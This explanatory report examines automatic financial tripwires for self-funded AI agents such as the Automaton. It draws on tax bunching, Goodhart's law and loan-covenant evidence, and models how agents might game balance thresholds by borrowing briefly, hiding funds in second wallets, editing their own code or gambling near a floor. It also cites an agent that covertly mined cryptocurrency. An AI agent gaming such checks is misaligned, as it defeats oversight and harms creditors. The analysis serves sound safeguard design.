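# Automatic financial tripwires for AI agents that hold and spend their own funds

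## Which AI agents hold their own money, and what would a financial tripwire do?

A financial tripwire is a rule that automatically restricts an AI agent when some measure of its money crosses a preset threshold. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, for example by running code or buying services. For most agents, a person or company pays the bills. A few agents control a cryptocurrency wallet or similar account and use it to pay for their own computing. These agents are called self-funded, regardless of who legally owns the money.

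A tripwire is appealing because it relies on the agent's balance, a number that a machine can read at any moment. Nobody has to work out what the agent is doing before the restriction takes effect. Lenders and bank regulators have used similar thresholds for decades, and borrowers and banks have sometimes adapted to them in ways the designers did not intend. A self-funded agent that can read its own balance might well do the same.

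### The Automaton

*Automaton*, an open-source program from Conway Research, is a much-discussed self-funded agent. Its developer, Sigil Wen, announced it in February 2026. When it first starts, the program creates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain, obtains a key to the services it needs, and starts on an opening instruction from its creator. A language model then repeatedly reads the situation, picks an action, calls a tool and reads the result. The program rents servers and model access from Conway Cloud, which takes payment in stablecoins (tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar) and requires no human account holder.

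The design addresses the cost of running always-on agents. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that these agents wake at intervals to look for work, and somebody has to pay for the model calls they make each time. Wen made the agent itself pay, so it stops if it doesn't earn enough to keep running. Christopher therefore describes the design goal as survival rather than completing tasks.

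Four tiers, set by the agent's credit balance, govern how it runs:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| normal | Uses the most capable models and runs its scheduled checks often |
| low_compute | Switches to a cheaper model, slows its checks and drops non-essential tasks |
| critical | Keeps model use to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue |
| dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

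The program also buys more credits automatically when they fall below $5 and the agent has other funds. A low credit balance can therefore mean either that the agent is short of money or just that it has not yet converted money it holds elsewhere. If the balance reaches zero, the program allows an hour's grace before it marks the agent as dead.

The critical tier is unusual because it restricts the agent by cutting its model use while also setting it "seeking any path to revenue". The Automaton also has a written constitution of three ranked laws. The first forbids harm and deception and takes priority over survival. The second allows the agent to stay alive only through "honest work that others voluntarily pay for", and requires it to accept death rather than break the first. When money is shortest, the agent must therefore use a weaker model to reconcile an instruction to find income anywhere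 with another that rules out most of the places it might find it.

COAI Research's *Position*, an AI safety group's analysis of the project, treats this tier as the point where stated values and actual behaviour are most likely to diverge. The group argues that an agent able to apply terms like "harm" and "genuine value" can also interpret them in its own favour. COAI Research did not test the Automaton and relies on work with other models, so its argument gives a reason to expect trouble but no estimate of how much. The worry applies even to an agent that doesn't fear death, as long as it has a goal of staying solvent and few honest options left.

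Two more features of the design matter for any tripwire. The language model receives the agent's credit balance and current tier on every turn, so it can see its slack, the distance between its balance and the next line. The agent can also edit its own source code while it runs. Conway Research forbids changes to the constitution and logs all other edits, but COAI Research objects that the agent's own code enforces this ban, and that the agent can rewrite the code around it.

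### What a tripwire consists of

The Automaton's tiers already have the form of a tripwire, though Wen built them to make the agent's money last, not to protect anybody else. A tripwire has five parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold, a time to measure it, an action, and a condition for release. Designers have made quite different choices about each.

A financial tripwire can track different quantities. The Automaton's tiers are based on credits. *ironclad-schedule*, a code package on Docs.rs with similar tiers, adds credits and the dollar stablecoin USDC together before it picks a tier, so an agent isn't treated as poor just because it hasn't converted its USDC to credits. A tripwire could also use runway, the number of days the agent could keep going at its present rate of spending. Fifty dollars would last fifty days for an agent that spends a dollar a day, but only one day for an agent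 that spends fifty. Runway is probably closer to what a designer wants to know, but it depends on spending as well as money, so an agent can lengthen it overnight by doing less.

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, use runway throughout. Their system, EternalSeedBox, is a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos, each with its own Bitcoin wallet. Fixed rules, and no language model, make each server's financial decisions, so the thresholds are easy to see. They have run it so far against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server marketplace. Every twelve hours a server works through a list:

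1. If it has less than two days of paid server time left, it sends its whole Bitcoin balance to the richest live server in the fleet and lets its lease run out.
2. If it has less than thirty days left, it buys enough credit to cover another thirty.
3. If it is rich enough, it rents a new server and starts a copy of itself there.
4. Otherwise it waits.

The tripwire checks the figures only every twelve hours, so a dip that begins and ends between two checks doesn't trigger it, even though a separate monitor in the same system refreshes the figures every five minutes.

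Tripwire actions range from mild to final, and the tier names don't reliably indicate how severe they are. In *ironclad-schedule*, the low_compute and critical tiers double the wait between scheduled checks, and the "dead" tier multiplies it by ten. In the Automaton, "dead" means that the agent is stopped.

Release gets the least attention of the five. Without a good release condition, an agent that hovers at the line drops in and out of restriction with every small payment. One agent runtime documented on Docs.rs, a site that hosts documentation for code packages, avoids this by setting two lines. It escalates when a severity score reaches 0.7, relaxes only once the score has fallen to 0.3, and holds each state for at least thirty seconds. Engineers call the gap between the two lines hysteresis. Thirty seconds suits a program that is managing its own load but seems very short for a safeguard,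 since an agent could borrow money to cross the line and then cross back in less time.

In the Automaton and EternalSeedBox, the program enforces the rule on itself. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a floor enforced from outside the agent. A program on a public blockchain takes a fixed charge from the agent's account in every cycle of operation, without the agent's authorisation, and rejects the cycle if the account has fallen below a "survival floor". The agent cannot edit this check, but the check covers only that account, so it misses any money the agent holds in a second wallet.

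### Floors, ceilings and flow limits

A tripwire can trigger when a balance rises too high or falls too low. The low limit, or floor, is meant to stop the agent while it can still pay what it owes, and before it has almost nothing left and so little to lose from a fraud or a reckless bet. Both purposes require a floor well above zero. By the time the Automaton's final tier takes effect, nothing remains for creditors, and the critical tier just above it leaves the agent active with an instruction to find money. EternalSeedBox treats creditors even worse in principle, because its last act is to send its money away. Its servers prepay their rent and so run up few debts, but an agent that bought on credit and followed the same rule would have nothing left to pay its suppliers.

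A ceiling trips when an agent's balance rises too high. It guards against an agent that gathers resources or copies itself. Conway Research says a successful Automaton copies itself by starting a new server, funding a wallet for the child, writing the child's opening instruction and letting it run. COAI Research proposes a ceiling in the form of caps on the money and computing power that one agent or family of agents may control, with mandatory human review when an agent passes a set financial scale or number of copies. The Automaton's four tiers include no such ceiling.

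EternalSeedBox shows how closely money and copying can connect. A server may copy itself only if it would still have enough runway after paying for the child. The required runway depends on a trait called caution, *c*, which each child inherits with a small random change, and the published figures fit a simple formula:

required runway = 60 × (1 + *c*) days

A server with the default caution of 0.5 must keep 90 days of runway to copy itself. Across the permitted range, the requirement rises from 81 days at a caution of 0.35 to 114 days at 0.9. Capping every server's total runway at 81 days would therefore stop the whole fleet from copying itself. A 90-day cap would stop the default servers, but less cautious ones could still copy themselves. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulations, the less cautious lineages came out ahead, so a cap set for the average server would have worked less and less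 well.

In the same system, a ceiling could also trip for a bad reason. A failing server sends its money to the running server with the largest balance, which could then exceed the ceiling without having earned or done anything.

A flow limit instead caps what the agent may spend per payment or per period, regardless of its balance. Companies that sell wallets for agents commonly offer such controls. With a cap of $50 a day, an agent with $100 and an agent with $10 million can do the same damage in a day. The cap doesn't stop the second agent from getting richer, and it gives no warning that the first will run out of money on its second day. A flow limit suits a designer who worries about losses over a few hours, but one who worries about debts, or about an agent growing beyond its overseers' control, has to look at the balance or a better measure.

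### How independent can such an agent become?

How much a tripwire can do depends on how easily someone can still switch the agent off by other means. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of independence.

At Level 1, the agent uses tools, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and money, and can end the agent by revoking a password. At Level 2, the agent holds and spends its own funds and covers its own costs. At Level 3, it can also set up copies of itself on new servers and move its keys and memory to them, so it keeps running if any one server is lost. At Level 4, it can also revise its own strategies and code when platforms or markets change.

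The line between the first two levels is a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs on the right are model use, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. The margin can be thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model whose maker reports running costs of roughly a dollar an hour. An agent with that income and that hourly cost, running nonstop, would spend $168 a week and keep $32 before other expenses, so one bad week would push its balance towards any floor.

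Margins may widen, since Qu and colleagues describe the costs of running agents as dropping rapidly. But in April 2026, they saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cited a 2.5% success rate, published in 2025, on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. They also noted a lack of tests that compare what an agent earns with what it spends. Without such a test, a high success rate doesn't show that an agent is profitable. Still, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent can reach Level 2 by making money in just one narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

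A tripwire is also most effective at Level 2. The agent has capital, but it still runs on a particular server or through an account that somebody controls, and shutting that down disables the agent regardless of its balance. A tripwire could act through the same server or account. It is less effective at Level 3. Qu and colleagues write the condition for survival as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that the family of agents persists as long as new copies appear faster than anyone removes old ones. A floor or ceiling on one wallet then restricts only one member of the family.

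Qu and colleagues also compare ways to divide the money between copies and their developer. Each copy might keep its own wallet and all its revenue. All the copies might share one wallet, which would let the developer halt them all by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy could have two wallets, one private and one shared with the developer, and transfer a fraction of its surplus to the shared one whenever the private balance exceeds a threshold. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want to be paid.

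The dual-wallet model acts as a soft ceiling on an agent's private balance, though its purpose is to provide income for the developer. Suppose an agent clears $500 a month after costs and each month passes on 40% of whatever it holds above $1,000. Its balance climbs until the monthly transfer equals the monthly gain, which leaves it with $1,750 after each transfer. If the gain doubles to $1,000 a month, the balance settles at $2,500. The balance therefore has no fixed limit if the agent's income keeps growing, and a developer who takes a share of the surplus has little reason to want one.

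### Should agents have money at all?

Wen argues for the Automaton on the grounds that AI is now held back by a lack of permission rather than ability. *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (Cookie, 2026) summarizes Wen's essay. Agents get cheaper to run every year without becoming less capable, so Wen expects that most internet participants will soon be AI systems, hindered by an internet designed for humans. If agents have wallets and can buy what they need, the ones that create value will survive and fund offspring, which pay part of their revenue back to the parent. On this view, an agent's balance is already a kind of safeguard, because an agent that nobody wants to pay soon disappears.

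That last step is weak because a balance shows only that somebody paid, and people also pay spammers and fraudsters. COAI Research adds that the market argument assumes humans remain the customers, which becomes less true as agents trade with one another.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected two days after Wen's announcement. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Buterin opposed "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". Buterin argued that doing so now produces low-quality output that solves nobody's problem, and will raise the risk of an irreversible outcome once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Buterin also disputed the word "sovereign", because an agent with a wallet still depends on models that a few central companies train and host, according to EtherWorld's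 *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. This dependence undercuts Wen's rhetoric, but it helps anyone who wants to restrict such an agent, because a model supplier can refuse service however much money the agent holds.

Others would let the experiments run. Christopher reports that the developer Nader Dabit defends them on the grounds that people in cryptocurrency have often made progress by shipping something strange before anyone saw a use for it. Christopher would prefer to see more such agents in controlled settings.

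In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) see promise in cryptocurrency for agents because its fees are low and it does not require a human account holder. But they want its advocates to measure its benefit over ordinary payment systems, not just show that it works. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining cryptocurrency and AI. They also expect safeguards inside the model to prove inadequate as agents gain access to infrastructure, so they call for system-wide defences. An externally enforced tripwire would be one such defence.

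The law has no way to hold an AI agent itself responsible, and Qu and colleagues note that courts generally look to its developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot.

A common view in the payments industry fits that legal position better than Wen's does. It holds that an agent needs permission to spend but doesn't need its own money. A person or firm keeps the account and lets the agent draw on it for stated purposes, up to a limit. The agent then has no balance to which a floor or ceiling could apply, so a tripwire has to rely mainly on flow limits.

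## What does a balance reveal, and what does a threshold on it reward?

A floor or ceiling on an agent's balance protects people only if the balance changes with the harm the designer wants to prevent, as it does for some harms. But an agent that loses income when restricted has a reason to keep its balance within the limit, and the easiest way to do that may not reduce the harm.

### What the balance tracks and what it misses

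A low balance is a fair sign that an agent will leave debts unpaid. An agent with $50 can't pay a $300 server bill, and anyone who can read the balance knows this before the bill comes due. A high balance shows what an agent could buy. Qu and colleagues expect an agent to copy itself once its capital passes a "replication budget", roughly the price of setting up on another server. A balance ceiling below that price would keep the agent from paying for a copy.

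The balance becomes misleading when an agent has bills that aren't due yet or keeps money somewhere else. Here is how a floor of $1,000 would work on four invented agents:

| Agent | Measured wallet | Money elsewhere | Owed this month | Left after paying | Does the floor trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | $5,000 | $400 | $5,500 | Yes: a false alarm |
| B | $4,000 | $0 | $9,000 | −$5,000 | No: a miss |
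| C | $600 | $0 | $2,000 | −$1,400 | Yes: correct |
| D | $3,000 | $0 | $500 | $2,500 | No: correct |

Agent A can pay its bills from a second wallet, while agent B appears to have enough money until its model supplier sends the monthly invoice. A designer could fix both errors by adding the money held elsewhere and subtracting the debts, but would have to know about them first. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* why they are hard to find with cryptocurrency. Most public blockchains show every balance and payment, but under addresses that carry no names, and services called mixers make the payments harder to trace. An overseer might see $5,000 at an address without knowing that it belongs to agent A.

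Copies that share a wallet cause a similar problem. If five copies draw on a shared $4,000 wallet, each appears to clear a $1,000 floor, though the wallet holds only $800 per copy.

A ceiling has a different weakness because spending lowers the balance. An agent that pays $20,000 for a year's use of ten servers becomes harder to stop, yet its balance is $20,000 further below the ceiling.

Many harmful acts also cost very little. A phishing campaign needs only some model calls and a list of addresses, so an agent can run one even with a tiny balance. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximize revenue may discover that illicit work pays better than honest work. Such an agent's balance would rise further above a floor as it did more harm.

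When an agent loses money through a mistake or an attack, a floor can trip only after the payment, which is too late because blockchain payments generally can't be reversed. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000. A flow limit would have stopped both payments.

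The balance is also a poor guide to whether people can still switch the agent off. A host can shut down an agent that runs nowhere else, so an agent that has $1 million but runs on a single rented server is easier to stop than one that has $300 and copies at three cloud companies. A designer worried about losing control would learn more by counting the places where the agent can run.

### The incentive to reach the line

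Suppose an agent's true balance *b*, the balance it would have if nobody were checking, is below a floor *T*. The agent can raise its measured balance by *x* dollars, for instance by borrowing for a day or paying a supplier late. Doing so costs *kx*²/2, where *k* sets how fast the cost rises. The agent loses *L*, mostly in income it can no longer earn, if the tripwire restricts it.

To escape restriction, the agent has to close the whole gap, *T* − *b*. Going further would cost more and gain nothing. So it manipulates its balance when

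k(T − b)²/2 < L, which is the same as T − b < √(2L/k)

If *L* = $500 and *k* = 0.001 per dollar, raising the measured balance by $100 costs $5, raising it by $500 costs $125, and raising it by $1,000 costs $500. Every agent less than $1,000 below the line does better by manipulating its balance. If there are ten agents for every $100 of balance, about 100 of them move to the line.

With a floor of $5,000, the tripwire would then restrict only agents that actually have less than $4,000. With a floor of $1,000, it would restrict no agent that has any money.

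A designer who knew these numbers could set the threshold at $6,000 to catch every agent with less than $5,000. Agents that actually had between $5,000 and $6,000 would then have to spend an average of about $167 each to inflate their balances and avoid a restriction not meant for them. The correction also works only if *k* is about the same for every agent, because an agent with less than $5,000 and a generous lender would still avoid the restriction.

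Harsher restrictions widen the range over which agents manipulate. Raising *L* from $500 to $2,000 doubles that range, from $1,000 to $2,000. Making manipulation more expensive narrows it, but *k* has to quadruple to cut the range in half.

The model may also overstate how well the tripwire works, because it assumes that each extra dollar is harder to obtain than the last. The fee for a short loan is usually closer to a fixed share of the amount. If a lender charged 1%, an agent facing a $500 loss could profitably borrow to cover a gap of up to $50,000. Ceilings are even weaker, because an agent over the limit can send the excess to a second wallet, often for a small flat fee.

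### Bunching

When people or firms adjust to a threshold in this way, more of them than expected end up just on the safe side and fewer than expected just on the other, which economists call bunching. Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of threshold that cause it. A kink changes the slope of the incentive, as when each further dollar of income is taxed at a higher rate, while a notch makes the level of the incentive jump. A tripwire is a notch, because an agent one dollar short of the floor faces the whole restriction.

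Pakistan's income tax once had notches, meaning that crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on all of a person's income. Suppose people who earn up to $10,000 pay 10% of their income, and people who earn more pay 12% of all of it. A person earning $10,000 keeps $9,000, while a person earning $10,100 keeps $8,888. Anyone earning between $10,000 and about $10,227 would take home more by earning exactly $10,000.

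*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) found large, sharp bunching just below these notches in Pakistani tax records from 2006 to 2008. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule that in effect replaced each notch with kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced little or none.

Those taxpayers moved down to the threshold, as agents would if they faced a maximum balance, whereas agents facing a minimum balance would move up to it.

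Some people had incomes in a range where earning less would have left them with more money after tax. About 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed in that range did not lower their income. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, such as not knowing the rule, not paying attention, or being unable to change one's income easily. People with experience of filing taxes made this mistake less often.

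US evidence also suggests that bunching depends on how well people know the tax rules and can control their income. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found humps rather than spikes in the distribution of incomes, as one would expect if people control their income only roughly. Bunching at the bottom tax threshold grew between 1988 and 1994, as taxpayers slowly adapted to a reform.

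The published version, *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010), found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain it. *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) found that this bunching varied widely between areas and used it to measure how well people in each area knew the credit's rules.

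A self-funded agent is probably more like a self-employed person than a wage earner, because it makes its own payments and can time them to the second. An agent that sees its balance on every turn, as the Automaton does, is also unlikely to overlook the rule. The share of agents that respond may therefore be higher than the share of human taxpayers who do.

### Measuring the pile at the line

An overseer with records of many agents could measure bunching with the method Kleven and Waseem used:

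1. Sort the agents into narrow bins by balance and count each bin.
2. Set aside the bins around the threshold, where manipulation has distorted the counts.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining bins and extend it across the gap. The curve estimates what the counts would have been without the threshold.
4. Subtract the curve from the real counts. The surplus on the safe side is the bunching.

In the earlier example, the curve would predict ten agents in the bin that starts at $5,000, but the real count would be 110. The overseer can use this surplus of 100 agents to estimate how much manipulation costs. At ten agents per $100, the surplus means that agents moved from as far as $1,000 away. If restriction costs them $500, *k* must be 0.001.

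Frictions can distort this calculation. If 60% of agents never respond, only 40 move instead of 100, and the overseer would conclude that agents move from at most $400 away and overestimate *k* about sixfold. Kleven and Waseem correct for this by looking at people who didn't move despite having every reason to. Here, an agent $10 below the line could escape restriction for five cents. If 60% of the expected number are still there, then 60% of agents are probably unresponsive, and dividing the 40 that moved by 0.4 gives the true 100.

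The correction is still approximate, since an agent that ignores a five-cent escape might differ from one that declines a $300 escape. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) adds that frictions can also spread the pile out, and conventional methods may then understate the response and overstate the precision of their estimates.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, offers a simpler test of whether there is any manipulation at all. It counts cases in narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff, and then smooths the counts separately on each side. The test statistic compares the heights of the two curves where they reach the cutoff:

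θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

Here f⁺ is the height just above the cutoff and f⁻ is the height just below it. Without manipulation, θ should be about zero. McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can precisely control the vote share, and found no jump at 50%. The test gave strong evidence of manipulation in roll-call votes inside the House, where members can make deals and check that others keep them.

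The test can fail if equal numbers of cases move in each direction. This matters little for a minimum balance, because every agent near it has reason to raise its balance.

A cluster of balances at the threshold doesn't prove gaming, however. Some agents may have got there by earning more or wasting less, which is what the designer wanted. Kleven and Waseem could separate real changes from changes in reporting for wage earners because employers also reported their wages. They concluded that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings and the rest was a change in reporting. An overseer of agents would need a similar second source, such as suppliers' records of unpaid bills.

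These methods also need many agents. With a single agent, an overseer could count its daily balances instead, but each day's balance depends on the day before, so a cluster at the threshold might only reflect a month with few transactions.

### Goodhart's law

Once agents have moved their displayed balances above the threshold, a balance no longer means what it did when the designer chose that threshold. Before the tripwire, an agent showing $5,050 had about that much. Afterwards, 100 of the 110 agents showing between $5,000 and $5,100 actually have less than $5,000. A designer who found in old records that agents with $5,000 almost always paid their debts would badly overestimate how often agents now showing that amount will pay.

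This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Economists had found a stable statistical relationship between the quantity of money, interest rates and national income, and the authorities hoped to use it to control the money supply. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart generalized that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it to control something.

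In the example, the tripwire makes balances less informative mainly near the threshold, which is where it has to separate safe agents from unsafe ones. A balance of $8,000 is as informative as before, because no agent has a reason to fake it. The common short version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being any good once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong here.

### Gambling for resurrection

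An agent that can't fake its balance may take a bad bet instead. Suppose an agent has $1,200, the floor is $1,000, and a $300 bill is due. It can choose between two jobs:

| Choice | Result | Balance after the bill | Does the floor trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe job | Earns $50 for certain | $950 | Yes |
| Bet | Wins $400 (probability 0.3) | $1,300 | No |
| Bet | Loses $200 (probability 0.7) | $700 | Yes |

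The bet loses $20 on average, so it is $70 worse than the safe job. But the safe job is certain to trip the floor, while the bet has a 30% chance of avoiding it. If restriction costs the agent *L*, the bet is the better choice when 0.3*L* is more than $70, which means *L* is above about $233. At *L* = $500, the bet is better by $80 on average. Economists call taking a losing bet for a chance to avoid failure "gambling for resurrection".

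An agent near the floor can fake its balance instead of gambling. With the earlier value of *k*, it could take the safe job and cover its $50 shortfall by faking the balance for $1.25, which is much better for it than the bet. If a designer makes the balance impossible to fake, the agent is left with the bet. Better measurement on its own could therefore make agents near the floor more reckless.

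An agent can be tempted to gamble even without a floor, because once its money is gone it has nothing more to lose. Suppose an agent has $200 and owes $500. If it does nothing, its creditors get the $200 and it ends up with nothing. If it instead stakes the $200 on a 20% chance of having $800, it gains $60 on average, since it keeps $300 if it wins. The creditors' average payment falls from $200 to $100. The bet loses $40 of value on average, but the agent still gains because its creditors bear the loss.

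Companies have the same problem because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Jensen and Meckling analysed it in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Once a company has borrowed, its owners can gain by switching to riskier projects, since they keep the winnings and share the losses with the lenders. Lenders anticipate this and charge more or write restrictions into the loan.

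A floor well above zero still leaves an incentive to gamble, but at a balance where the agent has its own money to lose. The agent with $1,200 that loses its bet still has $700 after paying its bill, so it has gambled mostly with its own money, while the agent with $200 gambles with its creditors' money. The floor is worth having if the restriction it triggers prevents a second bet. The Automaton's critical tier would not prevent one, because an agent in that tier is told to look for revenue anywhere.

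### The judgment-proof problem

An agent can also owe money because it has harmed someone. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A party with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 in liability like one with $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has.

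In the model, a party chooses its level of care *x* to minimize

x + p(x) · min(y, h)

Here *x* is the party's level of care, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises. The party's assets are *y* and the harm is *h*. Society would want the party to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. When *y* is less than *h*, the party takes too little care, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes.

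*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% would reduce the expected harm by $1,000 but the person's expected payment by only $100.

The best economic argument for a minimum asset requirement is that it keeps out the parties that would take the least care, which are also the most likely to take part when they shouldn't. But it keeps out some useful parties too.

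Shavell illustrates the trade-off with an activity that causes harm of 100 with probability 0.1, however careful people are. The expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. A person with assets below 50 expects to pay less than 5 in damages, so everybody that poor would take part. The best asset floor is therefore 50. It stops the poor people who would gain only 5, and richer people who would gain 5 already choose to stay out. But it also excludes poor people who would gain 15.

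In Shavell's model, the best floor is always lower than the harm. Parties whose assets almost cover the harm already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them does more damage than good. A floor is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. By that standard, a floor would be hard to justify for an agent that writes product descriptions but might be easy to justify for one that trades with borrowed money.

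A floor also doesn't make the parties above it more careful. Compulsory liability insurance can do so if the insurer can observe how careful a party is and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, insurance reduces the amount a party stands to lose by being careless. In the example above, full coverage would cost 10, so people with assets between 10 and 50 who stood to gain 15 could take part after all.

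Shavell assumes that the state can observe a party's assets and that a court can take them, though the 2005 paper notes that parties can sometimes shield assets from liability. Both assumptions may be false for an agent's measured balance. Money borrowed for an hour raises the balance but won't be there when a victim sues.

The agent's own wallet matters less if someone else has to pay for the harm it causes. Today that is usually a developer or operator, who may have far more money than the agent and therefore good reason to supervise it. Qu and colleagues consider making an agent a limited legal person that victims could sue and that would have to carry insurance or post a bond. They worry that developers would use such an agent as a liability shield, for example by deliberately giving it dangerous work and too little money to pay damages. They would therefore keep the people who enable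 or profit from the agent liable as well.

### What if restriction costs the agent nothing?

The incentive model and the gambling example both assume the agent acts as if restriction were a loss. If *L* is zero, the range √(2L/k) is also zero, and no agent manipulates or gambles to avoid restriction.

Qu and colleagues assume that agents follow instructions and pursue a goal their developer set, such as surviving for a long time or earning steady revenue. Restriction gets in the way of either goal, so an agent that pursues one competently will avoid restriction, even without fear or self-awareness, unless something else in its instructions or training holds it back. For example, an agent that reliably put its overseers' rules above its revenue would have an *L* close to zero in practice.

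Agents with other goals might also act this way, because money helps with almost anything. Marino and Juels cite an agent that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba were developing. It opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. One case can't show how common such behaviour is.

Selection could produce the same pattern without any reasoning by the agents, just as it favoured the less cautious servers in EternalSeedBox. If restricted agents can't copy themselves, agents that happen to avoid being restricted will leave more descendants. After enough generations, most of the population would behave as if they were trying to avoid restriction, even if no agent had ever worked out what it would lose by being restricted.

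## What do borrowers do as they near a loan covenant?

Business loans offer decades of evidence on how people behave near a financial limit when they know about it and would be worse off crossing it. The limit is usually a maintenance covenant, a borrower's promise to keep a financial ratio above or below a set level for the life of the loan. The lender typically checks the ratio every quarter.

A common covenant limits a company's debt relative to its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Depreciation and amortization are accounting charges that spread the cost of equipment and other long-lived assets over several years. Lenders treat EBITDA as a rough measure of the cash a business produces to pay its debts.

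Suppose a company owes $40 million and has promised to keep its debt at or below 4.5 times its EBITDA for the previous four quarters. In March that EBITDA is $10 million, so the ratio is 4.0 and the company complies. By June EBITDA has dropped to $8.5 million, which raises the ratio to 4.71. The company has breached the covenant, even though it has made every payment on time.

A breach counts as a default, which gives the lender the right to stop lending, demand its money back and seize collateral, as Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023) explain in *Losing Control?*. Lenders seldom go that far. They usually review the borrower and then grant a waiver, which excuses the breach for a fixed period, often in exchange for new terms. The borrower has little choice but to negotiate, because the lender could still demand repayment.

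### The pile on the safe side

If borrowers try to avoid breaches, their ratios should bunch just inside the threshold. Dichev and Skinner (2002) looked for this in Dealscan, a database of private corporate loans. They found fewer loan-quarters (one loan in one quarter) than expected that narrowly missed the threshold, and more than expected that met it exactly or narrowly beat it. They also found that lenders set covenants tightly, as "trip wires", and that companies often broke them without being in financial distress.

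*Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* (Bordeman and Demerjian, 2022) reproduced this result and also found it in data from 2000 to 2019. But the result did not hold for debt-to-EBITDA covenants, the most common kind.

Poor data may explain the exception. Dealscan misses many of the changes lenders and borrowers later make to a threshold. Researchers also tend to calculate each company's ratio from its published accounts with a standard formula, although loan contracts define the same ratio in different ways. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (Dyreng, Ferracuti and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the actual ratios and thresholds that several hundred US companies disclosed between 2000 and 2016. In 14,623 comparisons, the usual method showed 2,854 breaches, while the companies' own figures showed 158.

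The usual method also showed no bunching at the threshold, but the true figures showed a very large jump there, including for debt-to-EBITDA covenants. The table gives the counts for three kinds of covenant and each group's average investment, measured as quarterly capital spending relative to the company's property and equipment.

| Distance from the threshold | Company-quarters | Average investment |
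|---|---|---|
| 50–100% on the safe side | 1,699 | 6.19% |
| 25–50% on the safe side | 2,378 | 5.17% |
| 0–25% on the safe side | 1,820 | 4.35% |
| 0–25% in breach | 35 | 3.94% |
| 25–50% in breach | 12 | 3.23% |

The count falls by about a quarter between the two safe groups nearest the threshold, then by 98% at the threshold itself.

Manipulation may not explain all of that drop. Lenders choose thresholds that a borrower can meet when it signs, so most cases should be on the safe side even without manipulation. Dyreng, Ferracuti and colleagues also found moderate evidence that lenders sometimes loosen a threshold just before a company would have breached it, so the company avoids a breach without any change in its finances.

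For anyone who oversees AI agents, the comparison is still a warning that a slightly wrong definition of the balance can hide bunching.

### Ways to stay within the limit

The company in the example missed its limit by about $0.4 million of EBITDA. Several steps before the test would have closed the gap:

| Step | Debt | EBITDA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | $8.5m | 4.71 (breach) |
| The contract lets it ignore $0.5m of restructuring costs | $40m | $9.0m | 4.44 |
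| It postpones $0.5m of advertising | $40m | $9.0m | 4.44 |
| Its owner puts in $2m, which repays debt | $38m | $8.5m | 4.47 |
| Its owner puts in $0.4m, which the contract counts as EBITDA | $40m | $8.9m | 4.49 |

The first of these steps is an add-back, a cost that the contract lets the company add back to its EBITDA. Some add-backs are sensible. A lender learns little about next year's earnings from the cost of closing one factory, and paying staff in shares uses no cash. But a company that restructures every year can use the same clause to leave out a normal cost of business.

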